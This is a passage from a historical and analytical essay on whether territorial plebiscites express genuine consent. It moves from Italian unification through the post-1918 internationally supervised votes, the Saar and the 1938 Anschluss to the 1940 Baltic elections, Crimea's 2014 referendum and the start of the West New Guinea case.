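The official count in the South appears fairly accurate. A 20th-century recount of the mainland returns found 676 more voters than officials had announced, out of about 1.3 million, and Fruci found no sign of organized falsification like Lucien Bonaparte's. Sicily's supreme court threw out returns that broke the rules, even when they helped its side. It rejected those of Ustica and Mandanici, where everyone, including women and children, had approved the union by acclamation.

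Many Italians believe otherwise because of Giuseppe Tomasi di Lampedusa's novel *The Leopard* (1958), in which a Sicilian organist votes No and then hears the mayor announce that the town was unanimous. Politicians in Sicily's regional assembly cited the scene as evidence in 2017. The scene describes well how a false count would feel to one man, but it is fiction, and the Sicilian vote was among the better conducted.

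Defenders also point out that the alternative to these votes was no vote at all. European rulers had long exchanged Italian territory without asking its inhabitants, as they had just done with Lombardy. The plebiscites let peasants and laborers help decide which state they would belong to, and publicly committed the new kingdom to the idea that its authority came from its people. After that, an Italian government would find it harder to say that popular consent was irrelevant.

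This is the best argument for the votes, but the new kingdom did not act on it. About 1.65 million men were registered to vote in the plebiscite in the mainland South alone. In the election for the first Italian parliament in January 1861, only about 420,000 men in the whole country could vote, roughly 2 percent of the population. Most of those who had approved Victor Emmanuel as their king, after the question was already decided, therefore had no say in choosing the parliament that would tax and conscript them.

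### Absolved or authorized

On December 31, 1851, Louis-Napoleon said that more than seven million votes had absolved him. "Absolved" was an accurate word, because he had broken the constitution he had sworn to uphold and wanted forgiveness. Voters can forgive a seizure of power, but that doesn't mean they authorized it, since he would have kept power whatever the result.

Private law lets people authorize an act after it has been done. If an agent buys a house in your name without your permission, you can ratify the purchase, and it then binds you as though you had ordered it. But you must know the important facts, and you must be free to refuse and leave the agent to deal with the seller. A ratifying vote could meet the same conditions, but the government would have to be ready to step down or hand the territory back if it lost, and voters would need good reason to believe that it would.

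Of these votes, Tuscany's came closest, because the ballot offered a separate kingdom, an option with a powerful backer. Savoy and Nice came next, since the treaty at least required a vote before the transfer took effect. The Napoleonic votes and the one in Naples fell well short, even where most voters were probably in favor.

The other votes can show acquiescence, and sometimes enthusiasm. The percentages don't help much in distinguishing the two, because both tend to produce a Yes vote of 99 percent. What people did when nobody was pressing them is more useful evidence, such as the Romans setting up their own ballot urn, or the French electing Louis-Napoleon earlier in a competitive election.

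San Marco in Lamis, in Apulia, is a case of acquiescence. Royalists there rose against the vote on October 21, 1860, and three people died. The town voted a week later. Its liberal mayor, Leonardo Giuliani, compared the change to a change of scene in a theater. He wrote that men who had hated the word Yes now wore it on their hats, and that some had paid a painter to do it in three colors. He took the decorated streets as a sign of "peace accepted". The townspeople had good reason to want peace, and voting Yes was the quickest way to get it, so their votes are weak evidence of whether they wanted Victor Emmanuel as their king.

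## Votes under international supervision after the First World War

Unlike the organizers of Italy's plebiscites, the Allies tried to provide neutral administration for votes after the First World War. Under neutral administration, no state with an interest in the result controls the vote. An outside authority governs the territory for a few months, supervises the electoral rolls, keeps order and counts the ballots.

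Southern Carinthia shows why it matters who runs a vote. Austria and the kingdom later called Yugoslavia both claimed the region. Osojnik and Maver (2021), in *Plebiscites in Europe after the First World War*, report that each side held trial polls there before an international commission arrived in July 1920. The Austrian poll found 63 percent for Austria. The Yugoslav polls found 55 percent for Yugoslavia in March and 90 percent in May. When the commission held the real vote in October, 59 percent chose Austria.

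Sarah Wambaugh, an American political scientist who observed many of these votes, was the leading authority on them. The history site Spaces of Internationalism quotes her *Plebiscites since the World War* (1933) as concluding that a vote in an area not thoroughly internationalized beforehand was "a crime against the inhabitants as well as against political science itself". She was a participant as well as a critic, since Time reported that the League of Nations had picked her as one of three umpires for its own vote in the Saar.

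The League ran only one of these votes, in the Saar in 1935, although many accounts credit it with all of them, including the biography *Sarah Wambaugh* from Spaces of Internationalism. Commissions of the Allied powers ran the votes of 1920 and 1921, mostly under the peace treaties, and reported to a conference of Allied ambassadors in Paris. The minister Andrew Bonar Law said in a parliamentary debate that this conference would make the final decision on Schleswig (UK Parliament, 1920). The commissions were therefore neutral only in that neither claimant controlled them. France, in particular, wanted a weak Germany and a strong Poland.

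### How the method worked in Schleswig

Prussia and Austria took Schleswig from Denmark in the war of 1864. Two years later Prussia promised the northern part a vote on returning to Denmark, but never held it. Denmark asked the peace conference for that vote in 1919, and the Treaty of Versailles set out the procedure.

1. The interested state withdraws. German troops and senior officials had to leave within ten days of the treaty taking effect.
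2. An international commission takes over. Schleswig's had British, French, Norwegian and Swedish members, with British and French soldiers to keep order.
3. The treaty fixes who may vote. Men and women aged 20 or over qualified if they were born in the area, had lived there since before 1900, or had been unable to return after the German authorities expelled them. People born there who had moved away could therefore come back and vote.
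4. Voters cast secret ballots in their own commune, or municipality.
5. Officials count the votes. They treated Schleswig's northern zone as a single unit but counted the southern zone commune by commune.
6. The commission proposes a boundary based on the votes, but also on geography and economics, and the Allies decide.

In the Schleswig plebiscites of 1920, about 74 percent of voters in the northern zone chose Denmark on February 10, and 80 percent in the southern zone chose Germany on March 14. Turnout was around 90 percent in both zones, and there was little violence.

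The zone boundaries affected the outcome. The town of Tønder voted heavily for Germany but went to Denmark, because it lay in the northern zone and the whole zone had to go to one country. Denmark had proposed the line between the zones, based on a study of where Danish speakers lived. But Denmark did not try to get as much land as it could. An early plan included a third zone farther south, which the Allies dropped partly because the Danes knew they would lose there.

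The French and Norwegian commissioners then proposed giving Denmark a fifth of the southern zone anyway, citing the treaty's clause on geography and economics. The British and Swedish members insisted on following the vote, and the ambassadors agreed with them in May. Denmark's king had meanwhile dismissed his government for refusing to claim Flensburg, the southern zone's main town, but he backed down after a week of protests.

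The border is still in the same place. The Germans north of it won a seat in the Danish parliament that September, which gave them some voice in the state they had voted against joining. Neutral administration partly explains this success. But Schleswig was also an easy case, because the two populations lived mostly apart and neither government was willing to fight over the result.

### Voters who ignored the census

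| Territory and date | Result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Schleswig, northern zone, February 1920 | About 74% for Denmark | The whole zone went to Denmark |
| Schleswig, southern zone, March 1920 | 80% for Germany | The whole zone stayed German |
| Allenstein, July 1920 | Almost 98% for Germany | All but three communes stayed German |
| Marienwerder, July 1920 | 92% for Germany | All but five communes stayed German |
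| Southern Carinthia, October 1920 | 59% for Austria | Austria kept it, apart from one municipality |
| Upper Silesia, March 1921 | About 60% for Germany | The League partitioned it |
| Sopron, December 1921 | 65% for Hungary | Hungary kept it |
| Saar, January 1935 | About 91% for Germany | The whole territory went to Germany |

About 98 percent of voters around Allenstein, in East Prussia, chose Germany, although most people there spoke Polish or the related Masurian dialect. Many were Lutherans with a long attachment to Prussia, and the Red Army's advance into Poland that July made joining Poland look dangerous. Neutral administration also came late. German police stayed on duty in Allenstein until June, and Poland complained that German officials were still helping to run the area. These defects were real, but they can hardly explain so large a margin.

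In the 1910 census, 69 percent of people in southern Carinthia said they usually spoke Slovene. If that share still held in 1920, and Slovene and German speakers were equally likely to vote, at least two in five Slovene speakers must have chosen Austria. Many did their business in Klagenfurt, which lay in the Austrian-run zone to the north, and thought of themselves as Carinthians first. A few days after Yugoslavia lost the vote, its troops marched back in. They left within ten days because the great powers told them to, and without that pressure Austria's victory would have had very little effect.

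The Allies had awarded Sopron, a mostly German-speaking town on Hungary's western edge, to Austria along with the surrounding region of Burgenland, but Hungarian irregulars kept the Austrians out by force. Italy then brokered a deal that gave Austria most of the region and let Sopron and eight nearby villages vote on their future. The irregulars left in mid-November 1921 and voting began on December 14, so Austria never had time to establish its own administration there. Austria objected to the electoral rolls, which Hungarian institutions had supplied, withdrew its representative from the supervising commission and at first refused to recognize the result.

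Hungary took 73 percent in the town, while Austria narrowly won the villages. Historians cited by Osojnik and Maver attribute this mainly to the town's old ties with Hungary, which is plausible, since voters elsewhere had readily ignored language. But because one side drew up the voter rolls and the other walked out, the 65 percent result is much weaker evidence than the same figure would have been in Schleswig.

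### Upper Silesia

The hardest case was Upper Silesia, a region of mines and steelworks that both Germany and Poland thought they needed. The peace conference first gave it to Poland, on the grounds that 65 percent of its people spoke Polish. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, proposed a vote instead. The American and French leaders objected that Poles could not vote freely there. They agreed to the vote when he suggested sending Allied troops.

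The troops did not keep the peace. Most of them were French. In April 1920 the commission's French chairman, General Henri Le Rond, decided that they should leave political riots to the police, who were German. In August Polish paramilitaries seized most of the territory. The uprising killed about 120 people and ended only when the commission agreed to replace the German police with a mixed force of Germans and Poles.

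The vote on March 20, 1921 was nevertheless peaceful. Almost 1.2 million people took part, 97.5 percent of those eligible. The rule that let people vote where they were born began as a French idea to help Poland, but it helped Germany. Many emigrants had moved to German cities, and most of those who returned to vote chose Germany. Their votes did not change the overall result, though they may have changed the result in individual communes.

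Germany argued that 60 percent of the vote entitled it to the whole region. The treaty did not support this, because it required officials to count the votes by commune. But it also required the commission to consider geography and economics, without specifying how much weight to give them. The towns of the industrial district had mostly voted German and the villages around them Polish, so any line that followed the commune results would have cut through a single network of mines, railways and factories. The British and Italian commissioners wanted to give the industrial district to Germany, and Le Rond wanted it to go to Poland.

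On May 1 the Polish leader Wojciech Korfanty announced in the press that the British and Italian plan had won, although the ambassadors had not yet considered either plan. A third Polish rising followed. Italian troops resisted it, the French stood aside, and German irregulars counterattacked. One historian puts the deaths in this rising at about 4,000, while another counts 2,859 violent deaths in the region over nearly four years. By either count, far more people died in the conflict over how to interpret the vote than in the months before it.

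The Allies could not agree on a border, so they passed the question to the League, which asked its Council members from Belgium, Brazil, China and Spain to draw one. Germany received about 70 percent of the land and Poland most of the industry. The city of Kattowitz, which had voted overwhelmingly for Germany, went to Poland. Both governments accepted the border in October 1921 and later signed an agreement to keep the regional economy working across it.

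Three commissioners working from the same returns drew two incompatible maps. Osojnik and Maver's view that no clear line existed explains this better than Komáromi's claim, in *The Question of Territorial Plebiscites After the First World War*, that the results clearly outlined the ethnic borders and the frontier followed them. The Allies would have done better to agree beforehand on how to turn a mixed result into a border. They also offered no option of autonomy or independence, although autonomy had considerable local support, so some voters who would have preferred to govern themselves had to choose between two states.

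### A register of protest, and places nobody asked

In Eupen and Malmedy, two German districts that Belgium claimed, the treaty let Belgium take over before the inhabitants were consulted, instead of providing for a neutral administration. Inhabitants who wanted to stay German then had six months to sign a public register kept by the Belgian authorities. Only 271 of nearly 34,000 eligible people signed, and the League accepted this as approval of the transfer.

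Napoleon's open registers had a column for each answer, but in Eupen and Malmedy people could only sign to object, and signing gave their names to the government they were objecting to. Everyone who did nothing counted as content. By Simmons's standard, their silence was not consent, because objecting was neither easy nor safe. The small number of signatures is therefore almost no evidence of what the inhabitants wanted.

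Most people whose borders moved never got a vote. Karch, in *Plebiscites and Postwar Legitimacy*, quotes the Allies' explanation to Germany in June 1919 that a vote was necessary only where a population's affinities were in doubt. The Allies applied this rule very selectively. The treaty's section on Alsace-Lorraine, which Valka.cz reproduces, condemned Germany for annexing the region in 1871 against its people's wishes, then returned it to France without asking them. French governments argued that Germans had moved in since 1871 and French people had left, so a vote would reward the original conquest. This objection is serious, but the Schleswig rule, which excluded recent arrivals and let emigrants return to vote, would have partly met it.

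Austria asked for votes in South Tyrol, which went to Italy, and in the German-speaking parts of Bohemia, which went to Czechoslovakia. The Allies refused both. Hungary lost two thirds of its territory, along with 3.3 million ethnic Hungarians. Its delegate, Albert Apponyi, had promised to accept the result of a plebiscite "whatever it should be", but the Allies replied that they were certain a vote would not produce a significantly different settlement.

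They had little basis for that certainty. As Karch points out, hundreds of thousands of people voted against the nationality officials had assigned them. Allenstein voted two months after the Allies answered Hungary, but they could have learned the same thing there by asking the inhabitants first. Conrad, in *Volksabstimmungen als ultima ratio*, counts 13 plebiscites that the Allies ordered in 1919 and 1920, and several of these never took place. In Teschen, for example, Poland accepted arbitration by the great powers while under Soviet attack, according to IPN's *Plebiscites in post Versailles Europe*. Wambaugh concluded that the Allies had avoided votes in every important area except Upper Silesia.

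### The Saar votes to join Nazi Germany

The Saar, a German-speaking coal region on the French border, waited 15 years for its vote. The Treaty of Versailles gave its mines to France and put the region under a commission appointed by the League of Nations. In 1935 its people were to choose between keeping this arrangement, joining France and returning to Germany. Almost every party in the Saar favored a return until Adolf Hitler came to power in Germany in January 1933.

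The League prepared the Saar vote more thoroughly than the Allies had prepared any of theirs. *Chapter III.—Plebiscite (34 to 40)*, part of the U.S. State Department's annotated treaty text, describes the arrangements. Only people who had lived in the Saar on June 28, 1919 could vote, so Germany could not win by sending in settlers. Foreign officials supervised 83 voting districts, and special courts heard disputes. The plebiscite commission ruled on 107,145 requests to correct the rolls. From December 1934, 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers helped keep order. France and Germany sent none. When Germany held a vote in occupied Austria three years later, nobody offered voters similar protection.

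On January 13, 1935, 477,119 people voted for Germany, 46,613 for the status quo and 2,124 for France. Turnout was about 98 percent.

The ballot was secret, but the campaign was far from free. The Deutsche Front, a Nazi-led alliance well funded by Berlin, absorbed the Saar's Catholic party and had supporters in the police and local government. Its members went door to door asking people to sign pledges of support, and opponents faced threats to their jobs and pensions. Nazis boycotted Jewish shops and promised retribution after the vote. Wambaugh recorded complaints of a "reign of terror". The secret ballot could protect voters who trusted it, but not anyone who wanted to speak at a meeting or sell an opposition newspaper.

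Intimidation very likely increased the margin, but most Saarlanders probably did want to be part of Germany in 1935. For the status quo to have had equal support, about 215,000 people, or 45 percent of those who voted for Germany, would have had to vote against their real wishes in a secret ballot that foreigners counted. Wambaugh thought in mid-1934, after the Nazis had murdered prominent Catholics in Germany, that the odds were even, and more than 70 Saar priests campaigned that winter against returning to Hitler's rule. But the bishops responsible for the Saar supported return. In 1955, when the Saar was again separate from Germany and no Nazi government was threatening anyone, 68 percent of voters rejected a plan for a European status, and the territory soon joined West Germany.

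It is harder to say whether their vote authorized the government they got. They could hardly claim not to know what Hitler's rule meant. He had been in power for two years, and Cavendish notes in *The Saar plebiscite* that some of his opponents had taken refuge in the Saar and campaigned there for League rule. The voters could also have refused him by choosing the status quo, the first option on the ballot reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Ballot for the Saarland Referendum (January 13, 1935)*.

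However, the alternatives to joining Germany were less attractive than they looked on the ballot. The status quo meant continued rule by a commission that Saarlanders had not elected and could not remove. France was a democracy, but very few people in the Saar thought of themselves as French. Socialists and communists had wanted to postpone the vote until Hitler fell, but the ballot did not offer that option. Voters who wanted to be German under a different government had to decide whether being German or avoiding Hitler's rule mattered more, and the treaty did not guarantee a second vote if they chose wrongly.

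The vote therefore gives Germany a good claim to the territory, but gives Hitler's government a much weaker claim to rule its people without elections. A majority can reasonably decide which country a region belongs to, since it can't belong to two at once. That doesn't mean the majority can also give away everyone's right to remove the government, including the right of the 46,613 people who had voted to stay under the League. Mill's argument applies even to those who voted for Germany, because they used a free vote to join a state that would not allow them another free vote.

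Germany took over the Saar on March 1, 1935. Many opponents fled, and an international refugee office later settled some of them in Paraguay. The new authorities began closing Catholic organizations. Johann Ludger Schlich, a priest who had campaigned for the return to Germany, soon had to flee as well.

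## Votes held under occupation: Austria, the Baltic states and Crimea

When the Saar voted to join Germany in 1935, foreign soldiers kept order and foreign officials supervised the ballot. Three years later, Austrians voted on joining Germany while the German army occupied their country. This was a staged vote, meaning a vote whose organizers fix the result by force, exclusion, missing options or false counting. A vote that ratifies a transfer after the fact can still measure opinion accurately, but a staged vote can't be trusted to do so.

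Organizers usually combine several techniques:

- Sending troops first. The German army entered Austria on March 12, 1938, four weeks before the vote.
- Excluding voters. The Nazis barred Jews and many political opponents from voting in Austria.
- Allowing a single list. Latvia's electoral commission rejected all 12 rival lists of candidates in July 1940.
- Leaving out an option. Crimea's ballot in March 2014 gave voters no way to keep the status they had.
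- Removing secrecy. In occupied parts of Ukraine in September 2022, officials took ballot boxes from door to door with armed men beside them.
- Falsifying the count. Zelmenis (2023), in *How Soviet "Legitimacy" Was Made*, found that one Riga polling station issued ballots to 9,763 voters in 1940 and recorded 9,775 votes for the only list.

### Austria's two plebiscites

Austria's chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, had planned his own vote on independence. He ruled as a dictator; his predecessor had shut down parliament in 1933 and banned both the Nazis and the Social Democrats. On February 12, 1938, Hitler pressed Schuschnigg into an agreement that put Arthur Seyss-Inquart, a Nazi sympathizer, in charge of the police. The agreement also led to an amnesty for 3,000 Nazis, according to *Austria 1918-1938*, a chronology from the Documentation Centre of Austrian Resistance (DÖW). Schuschnigg tried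 to recover on March 9 by announcing that the vote would take place four days later.

Schuschnigg's rules were slanted too. The New Zealand newspaper article *Austrian Plebiscite* (Evening Post, 1938) reports that every ballot would have "Ja" printed on it and count as a Yes even if the voter wrote No across it. Anyone who wanted to vote No would have to ask for a special paper. The minimum age was 24, which excluded many young Nazis.

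Hitler claimed that the vote would be fraudulent and said Germany would never accept the result, according to *A political union*. His criticism of the rules had some merit, but the vote he held a month later suggests that he was not concerned about fairness. Schuschnigg looked likely to win, and a majority for independence would have made it much harder to present an invasion as a liberation. On March 11 Germany demanded that Schuschnigg cancel the vote and then that he resign, and he did both. German troops crossed the border the next morning. On March 13 a new government under Seyss-Inquart declared Austria part of the German Reich.

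Hitler's vote followed on April 10. Voters gave a single Yes or No to both the reunification "enacted on 13 March 1938" and Hitler's list of parliamentary candidates, so they could not support joining Germany while rejecting Nazi rule. German History in Documents and Images notes that the circle for Yes was larger than the one for No.

Josef Bürckel, who had worked on the Nazi campaign in the Saar, ran the one in Austria. DÖW's *Die propagandistische Vorbereitung der Volksabstimmung* (1988) prints documents from his files and the press. Bürckel took control of the Austrian newspapers on March 16. A propaganda film told voters that any mark other than a cross in the Yes circle would make the ballot invalid. Teachers had pupils draw the ballot from memory so that they could explain it at home. A factory printed "Here is your Yes" on a million matchboxes.

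Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, organized polling day so that nobody could abstain unnoticed. Each party worker watched at most five apartment buildings and had a list of the voters in them. The workers delivered a written reminder to anyone who had not voted by one o'clock, then returned at three and every half hour after that. Voters received a badge after voting, so by the afternoon people without one stood out.

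Although polling stations had booths, a Vienna newspaper reported, apparently with pride, that nobody at one station agreed to use them until well past noon. Bürckel controlled the paper, and it may have embellished the story, but other documents also suggest that voting was not secret. At a cellulose factory in Hallein, where many workers were former communists, some asked to vote openly so that they would not be suspected if their district produced any No votes. At half past twelve, with the polls still open, the election office in Burgenland reported that 75 percent of the electorate had voted and that four people had voted No, which it could hardly have known if the ballot had been secret.

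The official result was 99.73 percent Yes, on a turnout of 99.71 percent. About 360,000 people could not vote, though DÖW's *The Plebiscite* gives a range of 300,000 to 400,000. The Leo Baeck Institute describes a surviving voter card that explicitly excludes Jews. If all 360,000 had voted No, the official count would still have been about 92 percent Yes, so the Nazis did not need to exclude them to win and were instead announcing who no longer belonged to the people.

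### How many Austrians wanted it

Schuschnigg's camp expected 65 to 75 percent of voters to reject union with Germany in his plebiscite. The historian Gerhard Botz, writing in Forum Politische Bildung's *1938* (1998), thinks this estimate was optimistic and notes that it already allowed for the government's power to manipulate the vote. He considers the remaining 25 to 35 percent the hard core of union's supporters. But the idea of union long predated Nazi rule, and in 1921, when Germany was a democracy, about 99 percent of voters in Tyrol and Salzburg had supported it in regional plebiscites.

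The mood changed within hours on March 11. Botz concludes that most Austrians then accepted the annexation, either openly or by passively waiting to see what happened. He attributes the 99.7 percent Yes vote not simply to forgery but to a mixture of terror, social pressure, skillful propaganda and economic hope, in a country with about half a million people out of work. The Catholic bishops and Karl Renner, one of the best-known Social Democrats, also publicly supported a Yes vote.

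There is evidence that much of this support was shallow. Some Gestapo reports suggested that only a quarter to a third of Viennese voters really favored annexation, and Bürckel himself warned against overestimating the enthusiasm of the moment.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they partly concern different dates. Independence would probably have won on March 13, with some help from Schuschnigg's rules. By April 10 a secret ballot might well have produced a majority for Germany, because German rule looked permanent and voting No could only bring trouble. But the invasion had helped create that majority, so Hitler could not fairly use it as permission to invade.

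### Parliaments elected to disappear

In July 1940 the Baltic states held parliamentary elections, each with a single list of candidates, rather than referendums on joining the Soviet Union. The elected assemblies then applied to join.

Germany and the Soviet Union secretly divided the region between them in 1939. That autumn the Soviet government threatened Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania until they accepted military bases, and in June 1940 the Red Army occupied all three. Moscow sent Andrey Vyshinsky, the prosecutor in Stalin's show trials, to supervise Latvia. A memoir that Zelmenis quotes describes President Kārlis Ulmanis timidly asking whether he could change anything in the list of new ministers, and Vyshinsky replying that Moscow had already agreed to it.

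On July 4 the new Latvian government called an election for July 14 and 15 and gave parties until July 10 to submit lists. A former prime minister and a former war minister were among those who tried to run against the communist-led Working People's Bloc. According to the same memoir, Vyshinsky was furious that the electoral commission had considered registering a second list, and told it to find a legal reason to refuse. At least 24 of the Bloc's 100 candidates also sat on the commissions running the election.

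The Bloc had not campaigned on joining the Soviet Union, but the new parliament asked to join on July 21, the day it first met. Latvia's constitution, still formally in force, required a referendum on any change to the country's independence, but nobody held one. The parliament also lacked a mandate from a free election, which East Germany's parliament had in 1990 after a campaign fought largely over unification.

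| Country | Reported vote for the only list, July 1940 | Soviet Union admits it, August 1940 | Yes to independence, 1991 (valid votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 92.8% | August 6 | 78% |
| Latvia | 97.8% | August 5 | 75% |
| Lithuania | 99.2% | August 3 | 93% |

The Estonian figures for 1940 come from an opinion piece on eesti.ca, which adds that officials declared the other 7.2 percent of votes invalid.

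All three Baltic states were already under authoritarian rule, so Stalin did not overthrow a working democracy. In Latvia, Ulmanis had governed without a parliament since 1934, and some Latvians were glad to see him go. But the people of all three countries were still entitled to a free parliament before anyone gave up their sovereignty.

On July 23, two days after the assemblies met, the American diplomat Sumner Welles condemned the "devious processes" by which a powerful neighbor was destroying the three republics (Grassley, 2020, *Welles Declaration Anniversary*). The United States never recognized the annexation, and more than 50 countries took the same position, according to Clinton (2010), in *Statement by U.S. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton on 70th Anniversary*. Nonrecognition did not remove the Red Army, but it let the Baltic states argue in 1991 that they were recovering their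 independence rather than seceding.

The votes of 1991 are only indirect evidence about 1940, because most of the earlier electorate had died, but they are still informative. Hundreds of thousands of people had moved to Estonia and Latvia from other Soviet republics, and many of them could vote. Soviet troops were still in all three countries and had killed more than a dozen people in Vilnius that January, so voting Yes meant opposing the army, whereas in 1940 the army had wanted people to vote for the list.

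President Vladimir Putin wrote in 2020 that the three Baltic states had joined the Soviet Union "with the consent of the elected authorities". In the elections that chose those authorities, voters had only one list of candidates to vote for.

### Crimea's ten-day campaign

Crimea was an autonomous republic within Ukraine, with a mostly Russian-speaking population and a large Russian naval base at Sevastopol. In February 2014, after months of protests, Ukraine's parliament removed the country's pro-Russian president. On February 27 soldiers without insignia seized Crimea's parliament. With gunmen in the building, its members installed a new premier, Sergey Aksyonov, whose party held three of the 100 seats, and called a vote on wider autonomy. On March 6 they changed the question to joining Russia and moved the vote up to March 16. Putin at first denied that the soldiers were Russian, but acknowledged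 in April that Russian servicemen had been involved.

The ballot let voters choose between joining Russia and restoring Crimea's 1992 constitution while remaining part of Ukraine. That constitution had existed in two versions, one of which made Crimea close to independent, and the ballot did not specify which. People content with Crimea's existing autonomy could only stay at home or spoil their ballots. The Crimean Tatars made up about an eighth of the population, and their main representative body called for a boycott.

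Officials announced that 96.8 percent of voters had chosen Russia, on a turnout of 83 percent. In Sevastopol, which voted separately, the official figure was 95.6 percent. A member of Russia's presidential human rights council visited soon afterwards and reported local estimates that turnout in Crimea was 30 to 50 percent and that 50 to 60 percent of voters had chosen Russia. His figures came from conversations rather than a count, so they can't replace the official ones, but no credible independent observers were there to confirm either set. Russia signed a treaty of annexation on March 18.

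The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, adopted an opinion on the Crimean referendum that week. It found that Ukraine's constitution did not allow a region to vote on leaving, and that the presence of armed forces, the limits on free debate and the ten days' notice fell short of European standards. On March 27, 2014, the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 68/262 by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, declaring that the referendum had no validity and could not be the basis for changing Crimea's status. Russia had already vetoed a similar text in the Security Council.

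Zelmenis sees the Soviet takeover of 1940 repeated in Crimea, with military bases followed by an invasion, a hurried vote and annexation. The sequence does match, but public opinion probably differed, because joining Russia was much more popular in Crimea than joining the Soviet Union appears to have been in Latvia.

### When most people are pleased

Several independent surveys found strong support for the annexation. In April 2014 the Pew Research Center found that 91 percent of Crimeans thought the referendum had been free and fair. A poll by the German firm GfK in January 2015 found that 82 percent fully supported joining Russia and another 11 percent partly did. The political geographers John O'Loughlin, Gerard Toal and their colleagues found 86 percent support in December 2014 and 82 percent in 2019.

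Crimeans surveyed after the annexation had reasons to be careful, since Russian law had made it a crime to call publicly for territory to leave the country and some of the annexation's opponents had fled. Opinion before 2014 also looked more divided. A May 2013 survey for the International Republican Institute, an American organization, found that only 23 percent wanted Crimea to become part of Russia, although UN surveys a few years earlier had found much higher support. Even so, fear would have had to distort the later surveys enormously to hide a majority against annexation. A free vote in March 2014 might well have favored Russia, though probably with far less than 97 percent of the vote.

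Even if most residents would have agreed to annexation in a free vote, that would not make the annexation consensual. Suppose that Anna would gladly sell her house. Her neighbor finds this out, moves in while she is away, and leaves a fair payment on the table. She may be happy with the outcome, but she has not sold him the house. She had no chance to bargain, take advice or change her mind, and he would have moved in even if she had been unwilling.

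Consent is an act, and a favorable opinion is only a reason to expect it. A proper campaign would have let Crimeans hear the case for Ukraine, ask Russia for guarantees and learn what would happen to their pensions, property and passports. It might have changed some minds, and it would have given the losing side a better reason to accept the result. If a favorable poll could replace a free decision, any government could invade a territory and use a later survey to justify it.

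A majority in Crimea would also not have settled who was entitled to decide, because Ukraine's constitution required a national referendum on any change to the country's territory. This rule is arguably unfair to a region that could never outvote the rest of the country, and some democracies have agreed to let a region decide alone. Those are reasons to negotiate such a vote with Kyiv, but Russia's troops allowed the vote to go ahead without Kyiv's agreement.

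Russia mainly argues that Crimeans exercised their right to self-determination after an illegal coup in Kyiv, and that Russian forces only protected them while they did so. Putin cited Kosovo, which declared independence from Serbia in 2008 without Serbia's permission or a referendum. The International Court of Justice advised in 2010 that the declaration did not violate international law.

The comparison with Kosovo is weaker than it looks. When Kosovo declared independence, it had spent almost nine years under UN administration following mass killings and expulsions, and the countries that intervened there did not annex it. Nothing comparable had happened to Russian speakers in Crimea. The International Court of Justice declined to say whether Kosovo had a right to secede, and noted that declarations of independence can be illegal when connected with an unlawful use of force. Russia had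 promised to respect Ukraine's borders in 1994. Lawyers who defend the annexation have continued to work on the case for it. *"Crimea Acts" of 1954* (Lafitsky, 2020) includes a section on the need to strengthen Russia's legal position.

In September 2022, seven months into its full-scale invasion, Russia held votes in four more Ukrainian regions on three days' notice. Officials reported Yes shares of 99 percent in Donetsk, 98 percent in Luhansk, 93 percent in Zaporizhzhia and 87 percent in Kherson. Millions of residents had fled, and Russia controlled almost all of Luhansk but only parts of the other three regions. Russia annexed all four, and six weeks later crowds cheered Ukrainian troops as they retook the city of Kherson. The General Assembly rejected the annexations by 143 votes to 5. By the end of 2025, only a handful of governments, including North Korea's, had recognized any of Russia's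 annexations in Ukraine. American peace proposals that year, however, had raised the possibility of recognizing Russian control of Crimea.

### Why hold a vote at all

Before the 1938 plebiscite on Austria's annexation, Hitler and his deputy, Rudolf Hess, publicly treated the outcome as settled. In a speech at Königsberg on March 25, Hitler said that he wanted to add the annexation to German history and that the people should profess their allegiance. He also promised that the Nazis would never give back what they had once possessed. On April 7, Hess told a Vienna crowd that the annexation was an accomplished fact "whether others want it or not".

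The vote was partly meant to change the voters. Botz describes the mobilization for a near-unanimous Yes as one of the new regime's most important ways of integrating the population. Austrians who crossed the Yes circle in front of their neighbors had taken part, which made it awkward to say later that they had been against it. Opponents saw everyone else wearing the badge and could not tell how many shared their doubts. This helps to explain why organizers want 99 percent when 60 would win, since opponents would learn from a 60 percent result that many others had also voted No.

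A vote can also help persuade other governments. Sanjaume-Calvet, in *Statehood, referendums, and the plebiscitarian myth*, classes Crimea's referendum as "signalling", one that the people already in control of a territory hold to make their claim look serious and legitimate. He adds that since the Cold War other countries have often expected those seeking independence to hold a referendum. The "signalling" label fits only partly, because another state's army controlled Crimea. But Russia did need something to show to governments that might be willing to accept the annexation.

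Such votes probably persuade few governments that don't already want to be persuaded. Britain and France quickly accepted the annexation of Austria in practice, when they still hoped to avoid a war with Germany. In 1943, when the Allies were fighting that war, they declared the annexation null and void, although they had learned nothing new about the vote.

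## Decolonization votes with missing options or chosen voters

An organizer can fix the result of a vote by choosing the voters or leaving out an option, even without an occupying army or a false count and with UN observers present. Several of the votes that settled the future of colonies after 1945 had one of these defects, and the vote in West New Guinea was an extreme case of choosing the voters.

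### A promise to all adults

When the Netherlands recognized Indonesia's independence in 1949, it kept the western half of New Guinea. The Dutch argued that the Papuans there had nothing in common with Indonesians, and they began preparing the territory for independence. Indonesia claimed all of the former Dutch East Indies. In 1961 voters in the more developed areas elected 16 of the 28 members of a New Guinea Council, which adopted a flag and an anthem. Indonesia's president, Sukarno, ordered a general mobilization. Talks began early in 1962, and soon afterwards Indonesia landed paratroops in the territory, according to the United Nations' *Historical background*.

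The United States feared that Indonesia would side with the Soviet Union, and pressed the Dutch to give way. No Papuans took part in the negotiations. That February, an American official wrote that he couldn't blame the Dutch for doubting that Indonesia would allow a genuine plebiscite, but he thought the promise of one was the "essential face-saving device" they needed (Saltford 2000, *United Nations Involvement with the Act of Self-Determination in West Irian*).

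Under the New York Agreement of August 15, 1962, West New Guinea passed to a temporary UN administration and then to Indonesia, and its people were to decide before the end of 1969 whether to stay with Indonesia. All adults, male and female, were eligible to take part "in accordance with international practice". But the agreement did not contain the words "referendum" or "plebiscite", and it left the arrangements to Indonesia, with the UN advising and assisting.

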